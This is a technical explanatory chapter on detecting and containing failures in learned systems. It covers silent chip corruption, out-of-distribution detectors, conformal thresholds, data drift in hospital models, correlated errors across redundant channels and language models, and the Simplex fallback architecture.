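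Meta also counted six silent corruptions in 54 days while it trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,000 GPUs, according to the online note *Silent data corruption*. That is one per 3.5 million chip-hours. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis with one such chip each, driving 20 hours a day, would have one about every six months. If every corruption were dangerous, the chip alone would limit the car to safety integrity level 2. Most would probably be harmless, but the count includes only those that somebody noticed. A chip in a car also runs under different conditions from one in a data centre.

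In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues studied the wrong values that chip faults produce. They simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, held one signal at a time permanently at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small test programs. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a hang or a reported error, so nearly half of the faults that had any effect raised no alarm. Of the 600 million wrong values, 51 per cent were zeros and 48 per cent were other ordinary-looking numbers. Only 1 per cent were infinite or invalid, the values that software checks commonly look for.

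Exponent bits were also the least likely to flip, so a defective chip seldom produces a value like the 10³⁸ in the worked example. Clipping does little about the zeros and modest errors that the chip does produce, and these can still do harm when there are many of them. Faults in the GPU's scheduling circuits often corrupted between 20 and 75 per cent of the output from one of its processing blocks.

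Corruption during training can spread further than corruption in one car, because every copy of the finished model carries the damage. Training divides the work among many processors that regularly combine their results. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites a warning from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, that one corrupted result can contaminate the update for every processor.

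### Duplicated computation

The direct way to catch a wrong result is to do the computation twice and compare the results. Many car controllers contain two processor cores in lockstep, which run the same instructions while a circuit compares their outputs. This catches almost any fault confined to one core. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting faults by duplication takes twice the computation, and correcting them takes three times as much because it requires a third copy and a vote.

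Repeating a calculation on the same core takes less hardware than running it on two cores, but it takes longer, and a permanent defect may give the same wrong answer both times. Neither method catches a flaw in the program or the model, because both runs share it.

Running every calculation twice takes a lot of computing in a large network, so engineers look for the calculations that most need checking. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into language models during training. Errors in one part of the attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each word influences the others, had little visible effect at first but did the most lasting damage. Their method repeats only that part and compares short fingerprints of the two results, while checking elsewhere for abnormal jumps in the size of the numbers. This adds 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time. However,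 the method assumes that faults are temporary, and a driving network would need its own study to find its weak points.

Operators can also test a chip by giving it calculations with known answers. One of Meta's test programs runs during maintenance and covers the whole fleet of servers every 45 to 60 days. A new defect would go unnoticed for half that interval on average, or about three to four weeks, and longer if the test's numbers do not trigger it. A second program runs brief tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet within days. A car could run similar tests whenever it starts.

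### Watchdog timers

All these checks depend on software or circuits that are still running. A watchdog timer detects when the program has stopped working. It counts down from a set time, such as 100 milliseconds, preferably using its own clock. Working software restarts the count before it reaches zero. If the program crashes or gets stuck in a loop, the count runs out and the watchdog resets the processor or alerts another part of the system.

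A watchdog timer detects when a program stops responding, but not when its output is wrong. A perception program can miss a lorry ten times a second and still restart the timer on schedule each time. A carelessly designed watchdog can also miss a freeze, because a background routine that restarts the timer may keep running long after the main program has frozen. A better design restarts the timer only after each essential task has reported finishing its latest cycle. Some watchdogs also treat a restart that is too early as a fault, because a program that skips some of its work finishes sooner.

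A watchdog's time limit must leave enough time to respond to the fault. The car with the muddy camera had half a second to notice the problem and begin braking. A 100-millisecond watchdog would detect a frozen perception computer well within that time, but if the computer then takes ten seconds to restart, the car travels 300 metres without it unless something else applies the brakes.

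## Detecting inputs a model cannot handle

If a model misses a lorry while every chip is working, hardware checks will not detect the error. Designers therefore look for a separate measurement that rises when the model is likely to be wrong. Most of these measurements are designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data.

### Confidence scores

The obvious way to detect an input a model cannot handle is to check the model's own confidence. The last layer of an image classifier produces a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax converts these scores into percentages that add up to 100. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. If a network trained on cats and dogs scores a picture 6 for cat and 1 for dog, its confidence in "cat" is e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + e¹), or 99.3 per cent.

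The formula cannot give the answer "neither". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that such a network may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. A photograph showing both animals gets a low confidence score, even though it is familiar. The researchers tested 14 image networks, setting the alarm threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. On average, over 60 per cent of the unfamiliar images passed too.

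A calibrated model that reports 99 per cent confidence is right 99 per cent of the time, but only for the mix of inputs it was calibrated on. A model calibrated on clear daytime images may be badly overconfident in fog. The National Academies note that calibration takes comparatively little data, provided the data closely resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

Language models have the same weakness. Li and colleagues took BART, a language model, trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on sentence pairs from two unfamiliar collections. At the same threshold, its confidence scores failed to flag more than 95 per cent of the pairs in one collection and 92 per cent in the other.

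That test used the model's internal probabilities. A chatbot advising a plant operator can also state its confidence in words, such as "90 per cent sure", but there is little evidence on whether this works better in safety-critical settings. The same model produces both the stated figure and the answer, so an unfamiliar question can distort both. The plant's engineers would have to compare stated figures with outcomes before using them as an alarm.

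### Distance from the training data

A second approach examines the network's internal features, the numbers in its last hidden layer. The designer runs the training images through the network and records the average features of each class and how widely they vary. For a new image, the detector computes the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the nearest class average in units of that variation. With two independent features, its square is (a/σ₁)² + (b/σ₂)², where a and b are the differences from the average and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. If the standard deviations are 1 and 10, a difference of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second.

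The method fails if the network never learned the features that would set the new input apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. The detector had a 0.537 chance of ranking a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one (a measure called AUROC), compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

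In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on medical and industrial images and found a less obvious gap. One network classified skin lesions, and the unfamiliar images contained ink marks. The Mahalanobis detector was better at detecting red ink than black, with an AUROC 31.5 per cent higher, even though red ink looks more like a lesion. This is probably because colour already varies widely in the network's features, so the distance formula gives it little weight, as with the second feature in the example above.

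The inks that detectors tended to miss also lowered the classifier's accuracy, by 9 percentage points for black and 20 for purple. Removing the most colour-sensitive directions before measuring the distance narrowed the gap for several detectors, but designers can correct a weakness like this only if they know about it.

Another remedy is to train the model with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues used cups and skyscrapers as the training examples for this class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Training on far more varied data helps more, though even the largest network they tested could not separate all the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones.

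### Disagreement within an ensemble

Networks trained separately for the same task tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Designers can let such an ensemble vote on the answer and also use the amount of disagreement as an alarm for unfamiliar inputs.

*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors on a model already in use at a cancer hospital. The model combines five networks that each draw the outline of the liver on a scan. Three readers judged the outlines and counted one as a failure if it needed major editing. The best detector measured how much of the two outlines from each pair of networks lay within 2 millimetres of each other, and raised an alarm when the average across all pairs was too low.

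| Detector | Failures detected, internal scans | False alarms, internal | Failures detected, external scans | False alarms, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 54% | 20% | 40% | 48% |
| Ensemble, overlap of volumes | 85% | 23% | 100% | 24% |
| Ensemble, agreement of surfaces | 100% | 12% | 100% | 23% |

The internal test had only 13 failures among 400 patients, and the external test had only 5 among 100. A detector that catches 85 per cent of failures in the long run would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of catching all 18. On the internal scans, the best detector raised about 46 false alarms along with its 13 correct ones, which is probably tolerable when a radiologist only has to check an outline after each alarm. The thresholds came from another 400 patients whose scans a radiologist had labelled, and Bennett and colleagues warn that a hospital may have to repeat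 this work whenever the model changes.

Li and colleagues object to ensembles on theoretical grounds, arguing that the networks become more alike as the training data grow, so they disagree less even about inputs that are still unfamiliar. The liver results show that disagreement can still be a good warning of failure in practice, at least for a model whose failures mostly involve unusual anatomy.

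### Conformal prediction

All these detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from data and guarantees a limit on the rate of false alarms.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets an anomaly threshold using 19 successful robot runs and an allowed false-alarm rate, α, of 5 per cent. The researchers took the highest anomaly score from each run, sorted these n scores from lowest to highest, and chose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 19 runs, that position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores.

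Suppose the robot completes a twentieth successful run under the same conditions. If the 20 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new run has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent, whatever the detector measures and however its scores are distributed.

The same procedure can produce a list of diagnoses that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with probability at least 1 − α. For each calibration patient, the score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis whose score falls within the threshold. The list gets longer when the model spreads its probability across more diagnoses.

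This coverage is an average over patients. If 95 per cent of patients have a common condition and their lists are right 92 per cent of the time, overall coverage can be 90 per cent even though the lists for the other patients are right only 52 per cent of the time. Coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 runs, about 1 in 7 sets will produce a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 10 per cent.

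For robots, the guarantee covers only false alarms on successful runs, not failure detection. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, explain that guaranteeing detection would require examples of failures, which are often dangerous to collect and never cover every possible failure.

Exchangeability fails when conditions change. If engineers calibrate a robot in bright light and a hospital uses it in dim light, the new runs no longer come from the same mix as the calibration runs, and the false-alarm rate can take any value. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* describes a system that guards against this by first screening out unfamiliar tissue slides. At a setting where 90 per cent of its alarms were correct, the screen caught 91.9 per cent of the unfamiliar slides. The remaining slides, about 8 per cent,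 would receive a guarantee that does not apply to them. The 90 per cent figure depends on how common unfamiliar slides were in the test.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a car's monitor flags 99 per cent of dangerous camera frames and 1 per cent of safe ones, and 1 frame in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million frames, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe frames, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about 1 per cent, are correct. At ten frames a second, the monitor raises a false alarm about every ten seconds.

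Cutting the share of safe frames wrongly flagged from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would make about half of the alarms correct. Catching the one dangerous frame in a hundred that the detector misses would hardly help, because it would add only one correct alarm.

A detector that does well on a test with equal numbers of normal and unsuitable inputs can still raise mostly false alarms in use if unsuitable inputs are rare. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99 per cent accuracy and a 2 per cent false-positive rate on 50 brain scans and 50 other images. If only one image in 1,000 were unsuitable, the same detector would raise about 20 false alarms for each correct one. The test was also easy, since the other images were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. The researchers say they have not yet tested harder cases, such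 as brain CT scans and corrupted MRI images.

### Persistence, combined signals and graded responses

An alarm from the car's monitor multiplies the odds of danger by 99, from 1:9,999 to about 1:101. If the alarms' errors are independent, a second alarm makes the odds roughly even, and a third raises them to about 97:1.

The simplest way to get more alarms is to wait for the next frames, but errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent because glare or mud usually lasts for many frames. Waiting for two more frames also takes 0.2 of the 0.5 seconds available to the car with the muddy camera.

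*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a detector for driving. A car predicts where nearby vehicles will go and soon afterwards observes where they went, and the detector checks the prediction errors for a lasting change. The designer explicitly trades off false alarms against detection speed by choosing an acceptable average time between false alarms. A longer time means slower detection.

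FIPER, a robot monitor developed by Römer and colleagues, measures how unfamiliar the camera's view is and how widely the robot's possible next actions vary. It adds up each signal over a short period and raises an alarm when both totals are too high. The researchers tested it on five tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope, and often changed the objects or their positions to provoke failures.

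| Alarm rule | Failures detected | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals, threshold varies during the run | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals, constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% |
| Either signal, threshold varies during the run | 100% | 95% |
| Either signal, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% |

The first rule had the best overall score, but the conformal guarantee does not cover its varying threshold. Even the constant threshold produced more false alarms than the 1 to 10 per cent the settings allowed, probably because the altered conditions broke the exchangeability assumption. Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm on either signal where a failure could endanger people. But a robot that stops during more than half of its successful runs would be hard to use.

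False alarms matter less if the first response causes little disruption. In an example from the National Academies, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead slows down and moves closer, which may let the camera recognise it. At night the car can turn up its headlights, and it can leave a wide margin around any unfamiliar object that might move. To support graded responses like these, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls for components to report "unknown" or a degraded status when their outputs are uncertain, so that the runtime monitor can choose a response in proportion to the uncertainty.

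### Missed people and late alarms

A model can fail on an ordinary input, and an unusual input is not always dangerous. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether detectors could detect when a widely used vision network had missed a person in everyday photographs, not road footage. Three standard out-of-distribution detectors had AUROCs of 0.525 to 0.543, barely better than chance (0.5). Most of the photographs resembled the training data, so there was little novelty to detect.

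The researchers then trained a monitor on examples of the network's misses, and its AUROC reached 0.929. When they set it to reject 5 per cent of the good images, the network found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images the monitor accepted, up from 64.3 per cent. In rain, snow and fog the improvement was smaller, from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent.

The comparison was uneven because the standard detectors were trained only on images in which the network found everyone, while the new monitor was also trained on failures. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Two of the standard detectors did better than the new monitor on sketches. The monitor also needs a second large network, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not measured the delay it would add in a car.

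Another criticism of FIPER's results concerns the length of the runs. A successful robot run ends when the task is done, but a failed one often continues until the time limit, so an alarm that simply goes off late will catch many failures. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced FIPER's signals with a clock that used no sensor. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that triggered no alarm. On one of those four tasks, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER scored 0.712.

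Römer and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that waiting until the end would probably give high accuracy, and they proposed a score that rewards early alarms. The clock never did significantly better than FIPER on that score. FIPER does detect something besides elapsed time, but its early warnings are weak. A quarter of the way to the time limit, its balanced accuracy on runs still in progress was only 0.53 to 0.67 on the four tasks with enough data, where guessing gives 0.5.

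### Slow drift in hospital data

A detector that checks one input at a time can miss a gradual change. If the average age of a ward's patients rises from 68 to 74, no individual 74-year-old looks unusual, yet the population has changed. To detect such data drift, a monitor has to compare groups of patients.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor they built for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Outcomes arrive too late for a quick check, so the monitor compares the model's predictions from the last 14 days with those for earlier patients. A statistical test then assesses whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a daily test would flag about 18 days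 a year even if nothing had changed.

The monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. After these changes, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier data, but with the 14-day window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. In a simulation on past records, retraining the model after each drift alarm significantly improved its predictions during the pandemic.

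A monitor that doesn't use outcome data cannot detect every kind of drift. If a new treatment saves patients who would previously have died, their admission records may look the same as before, and the model will give the same predictions, which are now too pessimistic. Hospitals therefore also need to compare predictions with outcomes, even if those aren't known until weeks later.

Drift can also bring back the base-rate problem. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found that a model used by the US Veterans Health Administration to identify high-risk patients got worse between 2016 and 2021. One cause was a fall in the combined rate of hospitalisation and death, so a smaller share of the model's warnings were correct.

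Routine changes can cause drift. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, mentions new treatment protocols and replacement laboratory equipment, and finds that it is often unclear who should monitor the models. The staff who replace a blood analyser may not know that a model depends on its readings.

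## Redundant channels and why they fail together

A hospital has weeks to correct a drifting model, but a wrong answer from an aircraft's flight computer may need correcting within a fraction of a second. The usual solution is to run several channels in parallel, each a complete chain from input to output, and combine their results. If one channel fails, the others mask the fault and the service continues. How much this helps depends mostly on how often the channels fail at the same time.

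### Two-out-of-three voting

In a two-out-of-three system, three channels do the same job and a voter passes on the result that at least two of them give. The system fails when two or more channels are wrong on the same demand.

Let each channel fail with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that two particular channels fail while the third works is p² × (1 − p), and there are three such pairs. The chance that all three fail is p³. Adding these gives

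3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.001, the result is about 3 in a million, more than 300 times better than a single channel. At p = 0.5, voting has no benefit because the vote fails half the time, just like one channel, and above that it is worse. The voter's own failures add to these figures, so engineers keep the voter as simple as they can.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, derive the same formula and examine its assumption that channels fail independently. They consider the assumption reasonable for physical faults if the channels have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. These measures don't make design faults independent, because design faults come from mistakes in human reasoning, and two people can make the same mistake.

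### The common-cause share

If 10 per cent of each channel's failures come from a cause that makes all three channels fail at once, such as a shared design fault, these shared failures have a probability of 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, and voting cannot remove any of them. The other failures remain independent, with a probability of 0.0009 per channel, and voting reduces them to about 2.4 in a million.

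| Share of failures with a common cause | Independent part, per million demands | Shared part, per million | Total, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 3.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1% | 2.9 | 10 | 13 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 100 | 102 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If 10 per cent of each channel's failures are shared, a three-channel system is only about ten times less likely to fail than a single channel, and 98 per cent of its failures are shared. Adding two more channels would hardly help, because a majority vote among five cuts independent failures to less than 0.01 per million but leaves the total at 100 per million. With three channels, reducing the shared portion from 10 to 1 per cent makes the system eight times less likely to fail.

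### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its software was conventional. The rocket carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software to measure its orientation and movement. One supplied the flight data while the other ran in parallel, ready to take over.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a routine inherited from Ariane 4. The routine aligned the units before lift-off and served no purpose in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. It converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 had, so the value exceeded that limit and the conversion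 caused an error.

The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed one 72-millisecond cycle later. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated a diagnostic message from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned so far from its direction of flight that aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

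The shutdown rule suited random hardware faults, but the hardware in both units was working, and the rule switched both off. A third identical unit would have shut down too. The board suggests that the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. It also notes that engineers had found seven variables at risk of this kind of error and protected only four, to limit the processor's workload. They left the variable that caused the failure unprotected because they believed it had a large safety margin.

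If a second team had written the software for the standby unit, that team might have protected the conversion against overflow. But the specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so both teams could have made the same wrong assumption about the rocket's speed.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to one specification, and the programs vote. Supporters hoped the teams would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

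Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

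Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases.

| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and some of these shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two angles at which this happens. The shared faults found in the first analysis all affected programs from both universities, so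 a common teacher does not explain them.

Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a vote among three, a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for the vote would have been roughly one in a million. In terms of the earlier calculation, the programs behaved as if about 6 per cent of their failures had a common cause.

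Knight and Leveson wrote the reply to answer criticism from Algirdas Avižienis, an early champion of N-version programming and a co-author of the taxonomy of faults, errors and failures, and from three of his former students. The critics objected that the problem was small, the programmers were students working without a common development method, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own six-program study, the critics had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson responded that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' earlier experiments, which also used students. They added that in the six-program study the critics had counted identical faults but never tested whether the programs failed independently, and that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA group that included one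 of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

It seems that independence cannot be assumed, though the size of the overlap will vary from problem to problem. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later study by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, one of whom was among the critics, still describes the correlation of faults as open to debate.

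### Correlated errors in learned models

Separately trained networks can share flaws because rare scenes are scarce in everyone's training data, and networks trained on the same images learn from the same wrong labels. Some inputs are also hard for any network. If glare has erased a lorry from a picture, every network that receives the picture will probably miss the lorry.

Researchers often measure this overlap as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two models err independently and 1 if they always err together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the probability that both are wrong. When the two models have the same error rate p, it simplifies to

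p² + ρp(1 − p).

For small p, the probability that both models err is close to ρp. When one model errs, the other also errs with a probability of about ρ, so a correlation of 0.1 between two channels has much the same effect as a common-cause share of 10 per cent.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured correlations close to 0.60 between the errors of image classifiers, even when the networks had different designs and separate training data. If two such networks are each wrong on 1 input in 1,000, both would be wrong on about 6 inputs in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if their errors were independent. A majority vote among three would fail at least that often, which is barely better than the 10 in 10,000 of a single network. The experiments used small, simple images, so the correlation between driving networks could be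 quite different.

Most of the recent measurements come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choices. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Voting among better models may therefore reduce errors less than their individual error rates suggest.

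*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the average error correlation, ρ, to calculate how many independent votes k models are worth: k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6.

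*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem with 15 models. Those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs, first collection, 9 models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection, 9 models | 77.7% | 84.2% |
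| Choice between two explanations, 9 models | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The comparison slightly favours the single model, because nobody knows for certain beforehand which model will do best. Agreement between models is still informative. On the first collection, Kohli's nine models were right 90.9 per cent of the time when they all agreed, compared with 72 per cent for the vote overall. This fits the liver-scan results, where disagreement within an ensemble was a useful warning sign. But the unanimous answers were still wrong about one time in eleven, so unanimity is weak evidence of safety.

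Estimates based on pairwise correlations can also understate how often all models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. Voting cannot produce the right answer if none of the models gives it. The 5.2 per cent estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that designers should count joint failures directly where they can.

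### Sources of diversity

Designers can try to make channels fail differently by varying who builds them, what data they learn from, what they measure or what question they answer.

| Difference between channels | Causes they may still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Programming team | Specification, hard parts of the problem | About N times the programming cost for N versions |
| Training data and network design | Scenes missing from all the data, the same camera image | Extra training and computing |
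| Sensor type | Power supply, clock, bad weather | Extra hardware and calibration |
| Method or task | Sensor data, if both use the same sensor | The second channel may not be able to replace the first |

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and have revived experiments with multiple versions of the same program. If one language model writes every version, however, its misconceptions may end up in all of them.

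Choosing models from different developers gives only modest protection. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models. With one method of reading judgements from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose slightly. The benefit was small partly because the models were often wrong individually, so many of their errors would have coincided by chance. If each model had an error rate of 0.001, chance overlap would be negligible and the same drop in correlation would remove more than a quarter of the joint errors.

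Designers can also train networks to make different mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues reduced the average correlation to zero this way, but the individual networks became less accurate. That loss of accuracy can still be worthwhile. Two networks that are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, are both wrong on 0.6 per cent of inputs. Two uncorrelated networks could each be wrong nearly 8 per cent of the time and still both be wrong no more often than that. However, they would then disagree on about 14 per cent of inputs, compared with 0.8 per cent for the original pair, and the car would have to deal with every disagreement.

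Using different sensors addresses the shared cause directly, because glare that blinds a camera does not blind a radar. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated separate sensors by giving each network a different two-dimensional view of a three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation more efficiently than separate training did, but the networks were still far from independent.

A second channel can also use a different method to do a simpler task. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a car's learned perception with a conventional algorithm that detects obstacles from lidar (laser) distance measurements. The algorithm needs no training data, and geometry determines how tall an obstacle must be at a given distance to guarantee that the algorithm detects it. But it detects only that something is there, so it cannot tell a pedestrian from a post or drive the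 car alone.

This last kind of diversity looks the most promising for learned models, because the two channels have the least in common. Nuclear engineers have reached a similar view of software. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites operating experience in which the main common-cause concern was software faults present in every identical copy, and describes diverse design as the established defence.

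### When two channels disagree

Two channels that disagree, like two glucose sensors, show that there is a fault but not which one has it. Suppose each channel is wrong with probability p = 0.001 per demand, and 10 per cent of those errors have a common cause. A single channel would be wrong on 10 demands in 10,000. Two channels would both be wrong on 1 and disagree on about 18. The second channel therefore turns about nine of the ten dangerous errors into interruptions, and its own errors add about nine more interruptions.

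If the system can quickly reach a safe state, the voter should choose that state when the channels disagree. Knight and Leveson describe railway signalling around Gothenburg in Sweden that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red when their results differed. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold and delay, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. The threshold and delay keep small timing differences from causing a disconnection, but the delay has to fit within the time budget.

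Where stopping is risky, the choice of how to combine redundant channels depends on which error does more harm. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares three ways to combine object detectors in a simulated car: accept an object if any detector reports it, if a majority do, or only if all do. The table shows how each rule performs with three independent detectors that each miss 1 per cent of real objects and report a phantom object in 1 per cent of empty scenes.

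| Rule | Real objects missed | Phantom objects in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector | 1 in a million | 3% |
| Majority | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All detectors | 3% | 1 in a million |

For emergency braking, missing a pedestrian is usually worse than braking for a phantom, which favours the first rule. But if the channels share 10 per cent of their misses, a car using that rule still misses 1 object in 1,000. It also brakes for every phantom, and needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

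Past error rates can help settle a disagreement between channels. If one channel is wrong once in 1,000 demands and the other once in 10, and their errors are independent, the first is right in about 99 per cent of their yes-or-no disagreements. These odds hold only under the conditions in which engineers measured the error rates. A camera that is normally the more reliable channel may lose that advantage in low sun. Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem by giving priority to the lidar algorithm whenever it detects an obstacle within the range where its detection is verified.

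If a car has no such verified channel, it can start with a mild response, as it would for an object it cannot identify. When the camera shows a clear road but the radar reports an obstacle, the car can slow gently at once and brake harder if the radar keeps reporting it.

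## Runtime monitors and verified fallback controllers

In the Simplex architecture, a learned model can drive a car while a simpler, verified controller stands ready to take over in time to avoid a crash. This can work because a lidar algorithm that is unable to drive a car may still be good enough to stop it. Lui Sha, who also worked on the lidar algorithm, pioneered the architecture for conventional control software, originally to let engineers try out complicated new controllers on working machines.

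### The Simplex architecture

The design has three components. The high-performance controller does the work in normal conditions, and nobody has verified it. The fallback controller does something more modest, such as braking to a stop, and is simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. The runtime monitor determines which of the two controls the machine. Together they repeat these steps many times a second:

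1. Sensors measure the state of the machine, such as its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle.
2. The high-performance controller proposes an action, and the fallback controller computes its own.
3. The monitor checks that the proposal has arrived on time and is safe to carry out.
4. If the proposal passes, the machine carries it out. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.
5. While the fallback controller is in charge, the monitor checks whether the machine has returned to a state safe enough to switch back.

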